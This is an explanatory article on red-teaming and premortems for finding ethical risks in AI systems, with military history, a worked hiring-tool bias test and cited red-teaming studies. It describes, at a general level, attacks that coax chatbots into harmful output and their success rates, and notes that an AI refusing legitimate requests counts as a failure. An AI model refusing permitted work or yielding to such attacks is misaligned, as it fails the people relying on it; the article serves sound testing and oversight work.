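# Red teams and blue teams for finding ethical risks in AI development, and why psychological safety matters

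## Red teams, blue teams and ethical risk: the background

A red team is a group told to find how a plan, product or organisation could fail or do harm. A blue team is responsible for what is being examined, and it responds to the red team's findings and fixes the problems. Armies developed the arrangement for war games, and computer security specialists adopted it as a routine test. It spread quickly among companies that build AI systems after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Some now use it to look for ethical risks, which are ways an AI system or its development could wrong or harm people even when the system works as designed and nobody attacks it.

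A Canadian case shows the kind of problem red teams look for when they test for ethical risks. In 2024 a tribunal held Air Canada liable for a wrong answer from its customer-service chatbot. A passenger was booking a flight after a death in the family, and the chatbot's answer was that the airline's reduced bereavement fare could be claimed afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow that, and the airline refused the refund. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) mentions the case while explaining why businesses want chatbots that do not make things up. A security tester could have passed the chatbot after confirming that it leaked no customer data and resisted every attempt to hijack it, and the passenger would still have lost money.

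### From war games to computer networks

The colours go back to the Prussian army and its Kriegsspiel, or "war game", in which blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy. The game's inventor, Georg Leopold von Reisswitz, showed an early version to the king in 1812, and the army adopted his son's improved version in 1824. The 1824 date comes from *"Game on!" A research project on the Prussian Kriegsspiel* (Henning, 2021), a study of 18 rule books that Prussian officers published between then and 1903. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) dates the army's adoption of the game to 1812. Players gave written orders to an umpire, who moved the pieces and worked out the losses, so the game depended on both sides trusting the umpire's decisions.

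A war game can have two sides and still lack a red team in the modern sense. Between the world wars, students at the US Naval War College played both the "Blue" and the "Orange" fleets, but no group had the job of thinking like the opponent. CIMSEC's *Being “Red”*, a history of the college's games, attributes the use of students on both sides to an assumption that opposing navies would have similar ships and use similar tactics.

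That job developed during the Cold War. Micah Zenko, who interviewed more than 200 people for a book on red teams, traces the term to the 1960s and the red of the Soviet Red Army, in The Parallax's *Why cybersecurity's future may be in the hands of the devil's advocate*. By then the RAND Corporation, a research organisation funded by the US Air Force, had been running games about superpower politics for some years. Emery (2021), in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, compares two games that rival RAND divisions designed in the mid-1950s. The mathematicians wanted a game that could predict the results of a strategy, so they fixed the effects of a hydrogen bomb in advance. A country that had not been bombed the year before lost half its capital and 30 percent of its population in a first strike. Their players used the bomb readily. In one round the United States and the Soviet Union opened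 with it, and the third player, a fictional Middle East, then occupied them both. The social scientists built a more realistic game that relied on the players' judgment and knowledge of history. Nobody in it launched a nuclear weapon, and one participant, W. P. Davison, recalled "a sense of crushing responsibility".

Emery credits the realism, arguing that it engaged the players' emotions and through them their moral sense. Two games with different players and rules are not enough to establish that, and Emery concedes that the mathematicians' players may just have cared less about the outcome or wanted to see how far they could go. But the contrast matters for anyone who wants an exercise to bring out ethical problems. Players in both games hardly ever argued in moral terms, so the design had to prompt moral concern, and a table of percentages gave them little reason to hesitate.

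Israel's version used argument instead of simulated battle. Its military intelligence failed to foresee the October 1973 attack that began the Yom Kippur War, and in 1974 it set up a department to prevent another such failure, according to Al Majalla's *How Israel misread Hamas*. People call it the devil's advocate unit, or Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for "the opposite appears to be so". A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the group's view, whatever they personally believe. The Catholic Church had such an office for examining candidates for sainthood, which Marchio (2023), in *Analytical Tradecraft*, credits to Pope Sixtus V in the late sixteenth century. Marchio also describes an American attempt to copy the idea for intelligence work after the 1973 war. The head of the Israeli unit reports directly to the chief of military intelligence, bypassing the analysts whose conclusions the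 unit disputes.

In the three weeks before the attack of 7 October 2023, that officer four times disputed the belief that Hamas did not want a fight, twice in notes to senior military and political decision-makers and twice in meetings, according to a television report summarised in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. The evidence is a letter the officer wrote in December, after the attack. If the letter is accurate, the unit did what its founders wanted, but the belief survived. The role itself may be part of the difficulty, because readers of a devil's advocate's note cannot easily tell whether it is genuine dissent, written by someone who holds the opposing view.

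Computer security adopted the military idea and made it much more concrete. Majumdar and colleagues credit the US National Security Agency with the first red teams of this kind, which tested the security of classified systems in the 1980s by playing the attacker. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the practice spread through the American government. The CIA created a "Red Cell", and the Army opened a school at Fort Leavenworth that taught officers to challenge their own side's assumptions. Security testers also began to check physical locks and whether employees could be tricked, as well as computers.

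### How a security exercise runs

Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime, so before the exercise starts, the owner of the systems authorises the attack in writing and agrees its scope with the red team. This document, known as the rules of engagement, sets out which machines and buildings the red team may attack, which it must leave alone, and how much damage it may do. A few managers, sometimes known as the white team, oversee the exercise. The blue team, here the staff who defend the network, usually gets no warning. In a penetration test, which is more limited, the defenders know that testers are coming.

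The red team then looks for a way in, perhaps an employee who will answer a forged email. It searches the first computer it gets into for passwords to a second, and continues from computer to computer until it reaches an agreed goal, such as the payroll database, or the blue team removes it from the network. Testers who enter a building at night carry a letter with the phone numbers of people who can vouch for them.

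The red team reports its findings to the people who must respond to them. Each finding describes one risk in writing, with evidence, and a good one lets the blue team repeat the attack. The blue team decides which findings are most urgent and chooses a mitigation, which is a change meant to remove or reduce the risk. Someone then tries the attack again. Majumdar and colleagues want the same cycle for AI and consider red teaming without it to be only for show. Their cycle includes a check that the mitigation has not caused a new problem.

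Red and blue teams can also work together and share what they learn during the exercise, which practitioners call purple teaming. The red team repeats one attack while the blue team adjusts its alarms until they detect it. This is quicker than waiting for a report, but the red team loses some of its independence, since people who solve problems together tend to develop the same blind spots.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

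Red teams work under rules of engagement that protect the organisation, but a war game in the summer of 2002 raised the question of how to protect the red team from the organisation. Congress had ordered the exercise, Millennium Challenge, which cost $250 million and set a blue team of 350 people against a red team of 90 under Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general. Zenko (2015), drawing on interviews with most of the senior officials involved, reports in *Millennium Challenge* that the US Joint Forces Command ran the exercise and had promised free play. When the blue fleet came within range, the red team struck first, with missiles from land, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft that kept off the radio, and with speedboats full of explosives. Nineteen ships sank, including an aircraft carrier, in five or ten minutes by Van Riper's estimate. The command refloated them. Its controllers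 then forbade the red team to fire on incoming troop transports and told it to place its air defences in the open, where the blue team could destroy them. Van Riper protested, was told that a real enemy would never have done what he did, and stepped down as commander six days into the exercise.

The organisers had reasons to continue the game. Real troops were waiting at bases across the United States for a landing exercise that had to take place within a 36-hour window, and stopping at the opening move would have wasted everything planned for afterwards. The blue team did learn from the first attack and beat off later ones. Officials' use of the result is harder to defend. They told the press that the game had validated all 11 of the major concepts under test, but the command conceded in its own 752-page report that it had constrained the red team "to the point where the end state was scripted".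 The Pentagon partly declassified one after-action report in 2024, eleven years after the journalist Nate Jones had asked for it (National Security Archive, 2024). B. B. Bell, the general whose fleet was sunk, drew a different lesson from the officials and, by his own estimate, had at least 20 red teams formed in his later commands.

### When the target is an ethical risk

In the argument over Millennium Challenge, nobody disputed that losing 19 ships was bad. With ethical risks, people often disagree about whether the outcome is bad at all. For example, a lender's chatbot might steer customers who have fallen behind on their payments towards a new, more expensive loan. It could do this while being polite, giving correct figures, keeping customers' data safe and doing exactly what the product team asked for. A red team would have no intruder to imitate, because any harm would come from the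 business plan.

Red teams looking for ethical risks also lack an agreed specification to test against. A security tester can look up who may read which file. The Air Canada case was easy to judge because the chatbot contradicted the airline's written policy, but the lender's red team has no such document setting out how hard a chatbot may press a person in debt. Gillespie and colleagues report that early AI red teams started work while designers were still wondering which harms to look for, and that testers had to draw up their own lists. Companies seldom explain how they decide what to include. Majumdar and colleagues recommend that the people with a stake in a system write down, before it is built, what it must never do. They also recommend a premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and writes down why. Both would give a red team something to test the product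 against, but someone still has to decide whose prohibitions count.

If the red team reports its finding about the loans anyway, the lender's product manager may well reply that the customers are adults, the loan is legal and some borrowers end up better off, and may be right. Security staff mostly agree that a stolen password reveals a security hole, though they argue about how severe it is and whether closing it is worth the money. More chatbot transcripts would not settle the argument over the loans, because the two sides can agree on what the chatbot said and still disagree about whether it was wrong.

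Ethical risks are also harder to fix than security flaws. A software patch typically closes a hole with little downside for anyone except the attacker. The lender could drop the offer, restrict it, add a warning or leave it alone, but most of those choices cost revenue that neither the red team nor the blue team has the authority to give up. Retesting is harder too. A tester can repeat a break-in the same afternoon, but learning whether fewer households are sinking into debt takes months and requires data from outside the company.

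Who takes part also matters. The owner of an insecure network is both the client and one of the likely victims, and so has a reason to want the truth, while the borrowers have no part in the exercise. Gillespie and colleagues see a precedent in social media companies, which at first had their own engineers and other employees judge what was harmful and often underestimated what women and minorities faced on their platforms. How much it helps to bring in outsiders depends on who is chosen. OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, but most came from cybersecurity or from trust and safety, the field that polices abuse on online platforms.

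Security problems and ethical problems can overlap. A user who coaxes a chatbot into writing racist abuse is a sort of attacker, and the result is an ethical harm. Much of what companies call AI red teaming deals with cases like that. The security method works fairly well for them but badly for the lender's case.

### Why the method needs psychological safety

An employee who thinks a product's loan offers exploit people can only argue the point to the colleagues who built the product and the managers who approved it, without the kind of proof a security tester has after breaking into a payroll database. Whether the employee speaks up depends partly on psychological safety, a belief shared by a team's members that it is safe to take interpersonal risks, such as admitting an error or objecting.

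A red team makes objection somebody's job, but this only partly overcomes people's reluctance to object. In a conversation published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Zenko explains that officers at a military headquarters work beside the same people for 16 to 20 hours a day, and that questioning the mission means questioning everyone in the room, so commanders assume that their staff cannot do it and bring in a red team. But a red team learns much of what it knows from the people who made the product, who must be willing to say where they cut corners, and the blue team has to admit that a finding is correct before it can act on it. Majumdar and colleagues call the attitude they want "blameless transparency".

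Red teamers also have their own careers to consider. Gillespie and colleagues point out that employees may not be free to refuse a red-teaming assignment, and that non-disclosure agreements may stop red teamers from taking a concern outside the organization. Researchers distinguish voice, which is raising a concern with people who could act on it, from silence, which is knowingly withholding it. One reason for silence is fear of retaliation, which is punishment for raising a concern, by dismissal, demotion or exclusion. Another is futility, the belief that speaking up would change nothing. Van Riper gave senior officers six copies of a written critique of Millennium Challenge and never received a reply.

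## How a red team searches an AI product for ethical risks

A red team looking for ethical risks does much of its work before the first test, because it usually has no intruder to imitate and no specification to test against. It decides whose interests to consider, recruits members who would recognise harm to those people, lists the harms it suspects and defines what counts as a violation. Then it tests the product, saves the evidence and writes up its findings.

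In a hypothetical example, a retailer plans to use an AI tool that reads job applications and passes some to a recruiter, who never sees the rest.

### Setting the scope

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of Microsoft's red team, which had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. It recommends first working out what harm a product could do in the place where people will use it, then working back to the ways that harm could happen, whereas testers tend to start from the attacks they already know. The same language model may help a novelist or summarise patients' records, and a made-up detail does far more damage in the records.

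Majumdar and colleagues centre the search on whether the system works for people's interests and whether it could work against them. The answers depend on which people the red team considers. The retailer wants fewer applications to read, the recruiter wants a good shortlist, and an applicant wants a fair reading and perhaps a reason for a rejection. Applicants neither buy nor operate the tool, so a red team that considered only customers and users would leave out the people with the most to lose. The retailer's red team therefore lists everyone the tool affects and records whom it has decided not to cover.

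The red team then needs a question narrow enough to answer. In *Red Teaming Artificial Intelligence for Social Good*, a UNESCO guide for organisations with little technical experience, Chowdhury, Skeadas and colleagues (2025) advise asking a specific question, such as whether AI repeats stereotypes about who does well at school, rather than whether AI is harmful. The retailer's red team asks whether the tool turns away qualified women more often than qualified men.

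A narrow question also limits what the team can find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and the rest automated. Some instructions told testers little more than to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single risk and listed its subcategories. The review concludes that an exercise cannot certify that a product is free of harms nobody told the testers to look for. If the retailer's red team finds no difference between men and women, it has learned nothing about how the tool treats disabled applicants. An earlier paper by two of the same researchers, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024), warns that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them.

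### Choosing the members

In its planning guidance, Microsoft advises product teams to consider red teamers' experience, demographics and discipline so that, for example, medical experts test a chatbot for health care providers. The retailer might recruit an employment lawyer, a statistician, a recruiter, an engineer who did not build the tool, and someone who has looked for work after several years of caring for children.

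Chowdhury and colleagues recommend choosing testers based on the type of harm. They suggest using a small group of experts to test for a narrow harm, including people with firsthand experience of the problem. If a harm shows up only across many users, they suggest inviting the public, with about one helper for every 20 participants. The product's developers may assist but must not control the exercise.

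Many red teamers work only with people from their own field. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of test prompts. All had a computer science background, and none had done red teaming with anyone from outside the field. Twenty treated red teaming as a search through the vast number of possible prompts for ones that break the model. Only three worked in industry, so company teams may be more varied. But the assumptions behind public collections spread when other people reuse them. Ten of the 22 had reused someone else's collection, usually along with its definitions of harm.

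The interviewees still made ethical judgments. One, building a test about stigma, kept only the stigmas that looked reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. Another favoured prompts about illegal acts over prompts about fake celebrity news, which seemed less serious. A third could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law differed between his home country and the place where he worked. A lawyer or a sociologist on the team might have disputed any of these judgments.

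IQT Labs had earlier taken a broader approach, auditing three AI tools between June 2021 and January 2023. It is part of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies. IQT's *Five Key Lessons for Auditing AI* lists the four perspectives it used to examine each tool: ethics, bias, security and the user experience. Without needing an attack, IQT discovered that FakeFinder, a tool for detecting deepfake videos, could reliably catch only face swaps. The tool's description didn't mention this limit, according to IQT's *Interrogating RoBERTa*, so an intelligence analyst could have trusted it to clear a video forged by another method.

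Red teamers may spend days reading disturbing material, and Bullwinkel and colleagues want them to be able to take breaks from it and get mental health support. Chowdhury and colleagues call this kind of support "psychological safety", but that is different from a team's shared belief that it is safe to object.

### Listing the harms and defining a violation

Past failures are a good place to look for harms a system might cause. Before auditing the language model RoBERTa, IQT (2022) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, for ones involving similar models. IQT used those failures to build an ethical matrix, a table with the people a system affects along one side and the things that matter to them along the other.

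Red teams can also take their risk categories from published lists or from what they observe. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed one person who set 22 categories before testing and another who read real conversations first, then sorted them into six kinds. Setting categories in advance keeps a test in line with its purpose but can miss a harm that nobody expected. Sorting afterwards can catch such a harm, but it relies on the sorter's judgment.

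Neither approach deals well with harms that come from a product's success. Yellow teaming is meant to find these harms. A product team imagines that the product has been widely adopted, lists the direct consequences, and then repeatedly asks what would follow from them. PyTorch's *Build Responsible AI Products with your own Yellow Teaming LLM*, a guide from the makers of a widely used AI toolkit, recommends considering five contrasts: good and bad effects, short and long term, intended and unintended, the company and its users, and individual users and groups. Its sample questions include what behaviour a feature would encourage and which social groups it might leave behind.

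Suppose the retailer's team tries this. It might predict that applicants will learn which phrases the tool favours and copy them. Applications would start to look alike, so the recruiter would learn less from reading them and rely more on the tool's score. People who cannot pay for advice on phrasing would fall behind. No single test would reveal this, because it happens only when many people react to the tool. The team would need to watch real applications to find out whether its prediction was right. PyTorch promotes yellow teaming mainly as a way to build better products and lower a company's risk. A team with those aims could easily overlook rejected applicants, who are not customers.

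The red team next decides what result would count as a violation. It does this before testing, as Chowdhury and colleagues advise, because a team that has seen the results can change the definition of a violation to fit them.

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in which five organisations submitted seven applications for testing. Under the rules that NIST (2025) set, an application committed a violation if it released something it should have withheld, or withheld something it should have released. A meal planner could fail by putting nuts in a recipe for someone with a nut allergy, or by refusing to give a recipe at all. Counting refusals as violations matters for ethical risks because a health chatbot that refused every question about pregnancy would never give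 an offensive answer to one, but would fail the people who needed help.

Even a clear definition leaves doubtful cases. NIST's annotators read the conversations afterwards and judged whether a violation had occurred. Of their 741 answers, 185 were "yes", 445 were "no" and 111 (15%) were "unable to determine". The tasks were simple and involved television spoilers, meals and travel. NIST used the meal planner as a stand-in for risks such as harmful bias, but whether a recipe contains nuts is far easier to judge than whether an answer is unfair to someone. Annotators judging real ethical risks would probably be undecided more often.

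The retailer's red team decides to record a violation if one group's pass rate is below 80% of the other's. US federal agencies adopted this "four-fifths" rule of thumb in 1978 for employers' selection procedures. The threshold is a convention, so a ratio just above it, such as 0.81, isn't necessarily fair.

### Running the tests

Microsoft's guidance recommends a first round of testing by hand to find out which harms are worth measuring. The retailer's red team might alter a few dozen applications, one detail at a time, and notice that the tool seems to mark down applicants with gaps in employment. It can then design a larger test to check whether the tool does this consistently.

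Red teamers have to play ordinary users as well as attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that a harmful answer is probably worse when a user gets it by accident than when an attacker tricks the product into giving it. Salesforce, which sells business software, has a practical reason to agree, since most of its users are legitimate, logged-in customers.

NIST's pilot tested applications in three ways: with fixed prompts, with people trying to make them break their rules, and with people using them for an everyday task. On a ten-point scale where higher scores mean more risk, a meal planner scored 6.3 with fixed prompts and 2.8 in everyday use, while an application for television viewers scored 2.3 with fixed prompts and 4.3 in everyday use. Testing with fixed prompts alone would have given a misleading picture of both.

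Generative AI can answer the same request differently each time, so one answer is weak evidence. To check an image generator for gender bias, Microsoft's red team wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without mentioning their gender. It ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand.

Chowdhury and colleagues describe a simpler test that needs no technical skill. The tester writes a request, changes the name and gender of the person in it, and compares the answers. In their example, a chatbot assesses two mathematics students with identical records. It describes both as capable, but says David has the potential to excel further, while Chineme's further growth depends on opportunities to build confidence and take part. Chowdhury and colleagues see a potential gender bias in the difference.

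That may be right, but Chineme is a Nigerian name, so the two requests differ in apparent origin as well as gender. The guide also prints only one answer for each student. Name rarity may also explain the difference, since IQT's audit found that RoBERTa tended to assign negative sentiment to rare names. A stronger test would use many men's and women's names, matched for origin and rarity, and run each one repeatedly. Chowdhury and colleagues caution that one biased answer does not always mean the whole system is flawed.

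The wording of the instructions can change the results too. Feffer and colleagues tried 45 sets of instructions on five AI models, using an AI system in place of human testers. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained examples and 14.4% when they did not. They succeeded less often when the instructions explicitly defined harm (15.1%) than when they did not (18.7%). This result is a poor reason to keep definitions from human testers, because the researchers suspect that a formal definition may trigger an AI system's safety refusals, which people do not have, and because all 45 sets came from just five originals that differed in other ways. Their advice to publish the instructions with the results seems sound, because readers cannot interpret a success rate without knowing what the testers were trying to do.

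As evidence, the red team keeps its instructions, the exact inputs and outputs, the product's version and settings, and the date. Somebody also has to judge the outputs, but large exercises produce too many for people to read. The organisers of a public exercise at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference had 164,208 messages to analyse and used software to detect hate speech. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that AI judges work well for simple tasks like this but are less reliable in fields such as medicine, where the Microsoft team asks experts.

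### From a result to a finding

The retailer's red team collects 200 past applications from men and 200 from women, all of which meet the written requirements for the same job. The tool passes 60 of the men (30%) and 42 of the women (21%), so women pass at 0.70 times the men's rate, which is below the agreed minimum of 0.80.

Another 400 applications would have given somewhat different numbers. To see how different, the statistician calculates the standard error of the gap between the two rates:

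√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.21 × 0.79 / 200) ≈ 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points.

The 95% interval for the 9-point gap extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from about 0.5 to 17.5 points. The tool probably passes qualified women less often, but the true gap could be tiny or nearly twice as large as the observed gap. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.50 to 0.99, so the team can't conclude from this test that the true ratio is below 0.80.

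A second test of the same size could easily miss the difference. If the true pass rates are exactly 30% and 21%, there is only about a 54% chance that its interval would exclude zero. The team would need about 370 applications from each group to raise that chance to 80%. Finding no significant difference in one small test is therefore weak evidence that the pass rates are equal.

The red team now has to turn the result into a finding that other people can act on. At Microsoft, for instance, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the mitigations. Bullwinkel and colleagues record the system, the person the red team was imitating, the procedure, the weakness and the impact, and their format does not assume that anyone meant harm. The template from Chowdhury and colleagues adds the standard that the team tested against, the likely cause and recommended actions. A finding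 about an ethical risk should also state how uncertain it is and who has the authority to decide, since the blue team may not. Put together, the retailer's finding might look like this:

| Part of the finding | Entry for the screening tool |
|---|---|
| Risk | The tool appears to reject qualified women more often than qualified men. |
| System | The current version of the tool, with the retailer's own cut-off score. |
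| People affected | Women applying for store manager jobs. They do not learn that software rejected them. |
| Standard | The team agreed before testing that a ratio below 0.80 would count as a violation. |
| Procedure | The team ran 200 applications from men and 200 from women, all meeting the job's written requirements. Files and settings attached. |
| Result | 60 men and 42 women passed: 30% against 21%, a ratio of 0.70 and a gap of 9 points (95% interval about 0.5 to 17.5). |
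| Suspected cause | The tool may mark down gaps in employment. The team has not confirmed this. |
| Impact | If the measured rates hold, about 90 of every 1,000 qualified women miss a chance they would have had at the men's pass rate. |
| Uncertainty | The true gap could be close to zero. The team tested one job and compared only men and women. |
| Decision needed | The head of recruitment must decide whether to use the tool while the team looks for the cause. |

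Reporting only that the tool is biased against women would be much less useful, because the blue team would have no test to repeat and the meeting would probably turn into an argument about the word "biased".

### Why rare harms escape

The gap between men and women was visible in 400 applications because it affected a large share of them. Suppose the tool also has a rarer fault, and in one application out of 1,000 it wrongly concludes that the applicant has a criminal record. Each test then has a 0.999 chance of missing the fault, and the chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. To bring that chance down to 5%, the red team needs

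*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995.

So a team needs about 3,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. The team had a 33% chance with 400 applications, and would have had about a 5% chance with 50.

Three thousand clean results would make it likely that the fault occurs less than about once in 1,000 applications, but would not prove that it is absent. If the retailer receives 200,000 applications a year, a fault just below that rate could still affect almost 200 people.

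The tests also have to be independent and resemble the applications the tool will receive, which is hard to achieve. One interviewee in the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues complained that BeaverTails, a widely used collection of harmful requests, listed more than 100 harmful actions, but most of the sentences reworded the same one. Three thousand rewordings of a few requests give much less assurance than the formula suggests.

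A tester with a good hunch can do better than these odds. Someone who suspects that the tool confuses people with common surnames could try a few dozen and find the fault in an afternoon. This is a strong reason to include people who have been affected by such mistakes. But the team can't tell from a deliberate search how often the fault occurs in normal use. They would still need a large, representative sample to estimate that. Automated testing makes such samples practical, and Bullwinkel and colleagues use it partly to estimate how likely a failure is.

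### Testing the whole system, from inception to retirement

The retailer's red team ran its test after the developer had built the tool and the retailer had chosen a cut-off score. Majumdar and colleagues object to red teaming that begins only when a product exists. They propose testing the AI model and also examining the wider system around it, including the people who use it and the organisation that runs it.

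A red team that examined only the model's scores could miss a disparity that the retailer's choice of cut-off had made much worse. Suppose the model gives each application a score, and that men's and women's scores follow bell curves of the same width. Pass rates of 30% for men and 21% for women would then mean that the two averages are only about 0.28 standard deviations apart. If the retailer kept the same model but lowered the cut-off until 90% of the men passed, about 84% of the women would pass too, a ratio of 0.93. If it raised the cut-off until only 5% of the men passed, fewer than 3% of the women would pass, a ratio of about 0.54.

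Majumdar and colleagues divide a system's life into seven stages and suggest concerns for the red team to raise at each. The table condenses these concerns into questions and adds one for the retailer.

| Stage | What the red team asks | A question for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Does this problem need AI? Who wants the project, and whom could it affect? What new problems could it create? | Would a shorter application form save as much time? |
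| Design | How might the parts interact unexpectedly? Will people rely on the system too much or learn to game it? How does it communicate uncertainty? | Can the recruiter look at rejected applications? |
| Data | Whom do the data underrepresent? What past bias do they contain? Could someone identify people from them or tamper with them? | Whom did the retailer hire in the years that the data cover? |
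| Development | Could training choices introduce bias? Who can alter the code or the model? What could go wrong where the AI connects to older systems? | Does the application form cut off long answers before the tool reads them? |
| Deployment | Do real users behave as the developers assumed? What still works if an update fails? | Do recruiters ever overrule the tool? |
| Maintenance | Does anyone monitor fairness as well as technical performance? Have conditions changed since training? | Do pass rates shift when the retailer advertises a new kind of job? |
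| Retirement | What happens to the stored data? What else depended on the system? Who keeps the record of its failures? | Who deletes the old applications? |

Findings at each level are supposed to guide work at the other. If the red team learns that recruiters never overrule the tool, it has a reason to test the model harder. If it finds a gap between men and women, someone should go back to the data to see whom the retailer used to hire.

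Majumdar and colleagues propose this but report no trial of it. They admit that it would require organisations to change how their departments work together, and that methods from computer security may not transfer well to AI. Many of their concerns at the development and deployment stages are about security and reliability, so a team interested in ethical risks would have to add its own. Cost is another difficulty, since a small company may be able to afford only one serious exercise before launch. Working beside the developers through all seven stages could also make the red team less independent, as purple teaming can.

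### Questions that tests cannot settle

The inception stage includes the question of whether the tool should exist at all, which no later test can answer. Suppose the retailer repairs the tool so that men and women pass at the same rate. An applicant could still object that a person ought to read an application before the company rejects it. The retailer could reply that tired recruiters skimming hundreds of forms are no fairer. A red team could help by measuring how consistently recruiters judge the same forms, but a better error rate would not resolve the applicant's objection, which is about what the company owes people.

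The choice of standard raises a similar problem. The team compared pass rates among applicants who met the written requirements, but the retailer might say it cares about how well people do the job once hired. If employment gaps turned out to predict slightly worse performance, some people would call the tool accurate and others would say it punishes women for raising children, and the 0.70 ratio is compatible with both views.

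It also matters when people take part. Job applicants who joined the retailer's exercise in its final week could show that the tool misreads their careers, but by then the retailer would have paid for the tool.

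## Exercises that challenge a plan before anything is built

While the retailer's screening tool is still a proposal, challenging it takes a few hours, and the company can easily change or drop it. But there is nothing to test yet, so the challenge depends on what the people in the room know or can imagine, and on whether they say it. One way to draw this out is a premortem, in which everyone imagines that the tool has failed and explains why. A team can also act out an emergency or appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the plan.

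### The premortem

The psychologist Gary Klein described the premortem in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. Collins, in *The premortem*, sets out Klein's procedure:

1. The leader explains the plan to the team.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. Each person writes down, alone, every reason they can think of for the failure, including reasons they would normally leave out to be polite or to avoid office politics.
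4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason at a time until the group has recorded them all.
5. The project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

Someone who predicts failure in an ordinary meeting can sound disloyal, but in a premortem the leader has already declared that the plan failed and asks the team to explain why. In one of Klein's examples, a team was writing software for planning air campaigns. A member who had been silent until then pointed out that the algorithms would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would help, but had been reluctant to mention it.

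A premortem for ethical risks needs a different announcement. If the leader says only that the retailer's project has failed, people will probably write about missed deadlines and recruiters who refuse to use the tool. A tool that turned away qualified mothers for years while saving the retailer money would not have failed in that sense. The leader could instead say that two years have passed, the tool does everything the company wanted, and a former applicant has just shown that it wronged thousands of people.

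Enthusiasts for the premortem often cite a figure of 30% from a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to Collins, they found that people who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess whether the extra reasons were any good, but Klein's article described the result as a 30% better ability to identify reasons correctly. *Conducting a Pre Mortem*, a guide from the Alliance for Decision Education, changes the claim to a 30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes.

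Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the premortem itself in 2010, but they measured only confidence. Collins reports that 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons did. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. In *Premortem* (2020), Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott found a similar fall in confidence among 53 students. Lower confidence is an improvement only in people who were overconfident, and the later recovery could mean that the students had fixed the plan or only that they felt they had.

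In a 2016 experiment described by Collins, Gallop and Bischoff divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into small teams and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in fitting a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The scenario came from a real project, so the researchers knew which problems had surprised the original planners. Teams that held a premortem identified more of those problems than teams that brainstormed. They also produced more risks that an expert panel, which did not know which method a team had used, rated as both creative and plausible. EFCOG, a group of contractors that work for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site and recommended the technique as a best practice. This evidence all concerns project and engineering risks, though, and people may find it harder to name an ethical failing of their own employer.

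Premortems can also steer people away from their own part in a failure. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot in which 2,345 people predicted sports results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing became less confident than those who imagined succeeding, but they blamed more of the outcome on things beyond their control, such as the weather or bad luck. They were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. These were individuals thinking about personal goals, and a team might behave differently. If teams respond the same way, the retailer's team would list hackers, hostile journalists and new regulations, and leave out its own decision to train the tool on past hiring. The leader could ask everyone for at least one cause that the team could have prevented.

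A long list of risks does not necessarily change the plan. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) studied ten teams at the start of a year-long video game project. On average, each team listed 17.8 reasons their project might fail and 16.7 mitigations. A common worry was that the games were too complicated, yet few teams simplified theirs.

Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have run premortems in government, warn that the results may leak and that participants may use the exercise to weaken or delay a plan. They have therefore held theirs quietly, in a trusted group, with no written record. People may well talk more freely that way, but the blue team then has no written findings to respond to. Recording each risk without the name of the person who raised it would be a reasonable compromise.

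### The role-played emergency

In a drill, people have to deal with a failure rather than just explain it, as they would in a premortem. *Data Ethics Emergency Drill* (Hanschke, Rees and colleagues, 2024) describes the equivalent of a fire drill for data science teams. Hanschke, a doctoral researcher at the University of Bristol, developed it with three data scientists from LV= General Insurance, which sponsored her studentship. The three data scientists did not help analyse the results. The researchers ran the drill three times with two UK teams, one of more than 50 data specialists at a large company and the other of three at a start-up that offers language-processing services.

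Before each drill, Hanschke wrote the scenario with one to three insiders. In the final version of the writing workshop, the insiders first list their team's values and the procedures that protect each one. They then think up emergencies and chart them by how likely each one is and how hard it would be to resolve. After choosing two or three, they work out how the news would reach them, perhaps through the complaints department, and arrange the story as a series of steadily more serious messages. Hanschke drafted several scenarios, had an insider choose one, and produced the fake emails and news stories.

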